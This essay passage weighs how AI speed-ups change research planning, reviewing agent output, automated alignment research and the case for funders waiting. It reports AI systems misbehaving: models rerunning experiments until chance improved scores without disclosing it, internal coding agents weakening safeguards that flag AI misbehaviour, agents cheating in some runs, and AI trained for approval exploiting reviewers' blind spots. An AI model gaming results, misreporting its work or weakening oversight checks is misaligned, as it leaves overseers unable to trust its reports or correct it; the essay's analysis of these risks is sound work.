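Work that needs a new idea has gained least from AI. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and that Fable's method did not help at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up clearly disclosed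 this. People had to check every result. Newer models that had apparently seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method.

### Specification, review and adoption

Suppose AI speeds up three-quarters of the work fivefold, while the rest, such as deciding what to build and checking the results, stays at human speed. The five years of building then become

5 × (0.75 ÷ 5 + 0.25) = 2 years,

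an overall speed-up of 2.5. Even if AI did its three-quarters instantly, the building would take 15 months. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate should take up more and more of people's time.

In formal verification, one of these tasks is writing the specification. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read carefully. Faster proving doesn't fix a specification that leaves something out, because a wrong program can still be proved to meet it.

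Review is also a bottleneck. OpenAI looked at scientific software that people had updated with coding agents and concluded that the bottleneck was now validating the agents' output. One of the projects was cyvcf2, a library for reading genetic data. "It's quite easy to go fast," Brent Pedersen commented on that work, but going far still took expert guidance. Reviewers of safety infrastructure may also have to look for more than honest mistakes, since OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI.

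Adoption depends on people outside the project. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, the paper behind OpenAI's study, lists responsibility and ownership as unsolved problems and advises working with existing maintainers where possible. An agent might rewrite a library over a weekend, but the maintainer responsible for it afterward may need months to trust it. Project Glasswing has a backlog of unpatched flaws because AI sped up finding them but not the work maintainers must do to fix them.

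Alignment research has a worse version of the review problem. Many people hope that each generation of AI will do the research needed to make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks are crisp: experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, such as judging whether good behavior in tests means that a model will behave well when it has real power. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgment is often wrong in systematic ways, so an AI trained to win reviewers' approval will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

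Combining the results is a fuzzy task too. Suppose three safety checks each miss a fatal flaw 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in one case in 1,000. If copies of one model designed all three and share a blind spot, all three could miss it in one case in 10. Researchers in other sciences eventually correct such errors by trying things out, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance, because a mistaken verdict could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model.

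Their argument is mostly theoretical, and human researchers share blind spots too. It is still a good reason to assume a much lower speed-up for judging whether a powerful model is safe than for repairing a library, since more computing power would do little about a flaw that no reviewer can recognize.

### The argument for waiting

A funder who expects better models soon could hold the money and use those models to do the work for less. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research. ARIA benefited from holding back £18 million when it canceled its machine-learning competition.

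*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also provides some direct evidence. It describes AI agents that worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, read the scores and tried again. They beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers got $150.

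The comparison favored the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs. More importantly, all of these problems already had public benchmarks that someone had to build, and shared evaluation software is one of the projects a funder would delay by waiting.

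In the time model, waiting for a speed-up might save $14.6 million and delay the product by only ten weeks. Suppose a fivefold speed-up arrives in exactly one year, and neither a team that starts now nor one that waits for the speed-up needs any set-up time. The early team does 40 person-years of work in the first year and the other 160 in about ten months, finishing after 1.8 years. The late team finishes after two years. At the Great Refactor's $456,000 per person per year, the early team costs $32.8 million and the late team $18.2 million.

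That is a strong case for waiting if the speed-up arrives on time, but if it never arrives, the funder loses a full year. Delay could also be expensive because attackers get the better models too. A single bug as costly as Heartbleed would cost more than 30 times what waiting saves, so waiting loses money on average if those ten weeks carry more than about a 3% chance of such a bug that the project would have prevented. The wider danger from AI could grow as well. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with its models' abilities, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down.

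The calculation also assumed that the late team could start at once. If founding the institution takes 18 months and nobody begins until the better models exist, the team finishes after 3.5 years. If the founders begin now, the institution is ready six months after the speed-up arrives, and the team finishes after 2.5 years. A few people could also spend the first year choosing libraries, writing specifications and tests, and getting router manufacturers to agree to install the results. Five people would cost about $2.3 million at the Great Refactor's rate, and most of their work would be useful whichever model did the translating. A funder can therefore delay the large hiring round and most of the computing spending, but shouldn't delay founding the institution.

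### Smaller teams with larger computing bills

With a fivefold speed-up, eight people could do in five years what once took 40 people. Eight good engineers are much easier to find than 40, and an FRO or a single DARPA performer could employ them. This weakens the case for a large institution whose main advantage is the number of people it can hire.

Some of the money saved on salaries will go to computing. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If the Great Refactor's 15 translation engineers used that much for five years, it would cost $45 million, nine times what Bradley and Sastry set aside for AI services. Prices may fall, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a plan from 2025 probably budgets too little for computing relative to staff. Saving $100,000 on the salary of someone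 who directs $600,000 of computing a year also makes little sense, so government pay caps become more harmful.

Large institutions keep an advantage where the work needs unreleased models, because they can spread the cost of strict security over more people. Even inside OpenAI, security rules change which models people use. In August 2026, the company required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, and computing power for Astra-class training fell 59% in a week. Most of the computing power taken from that training moved to other models.

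A small nonprofit that rewrites public code can use public models and avoid these costs. A nonprofit that studies unreleased models could work inside a secure site that a state institute or national laboratory runs for several groups. It would share the cost of guards and isolated computers but depend on its host for access.

Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. If two people leave a team of eight, the team loses a quarter of the people who understand the product, and a larger computing budget won't replace them by the next release.
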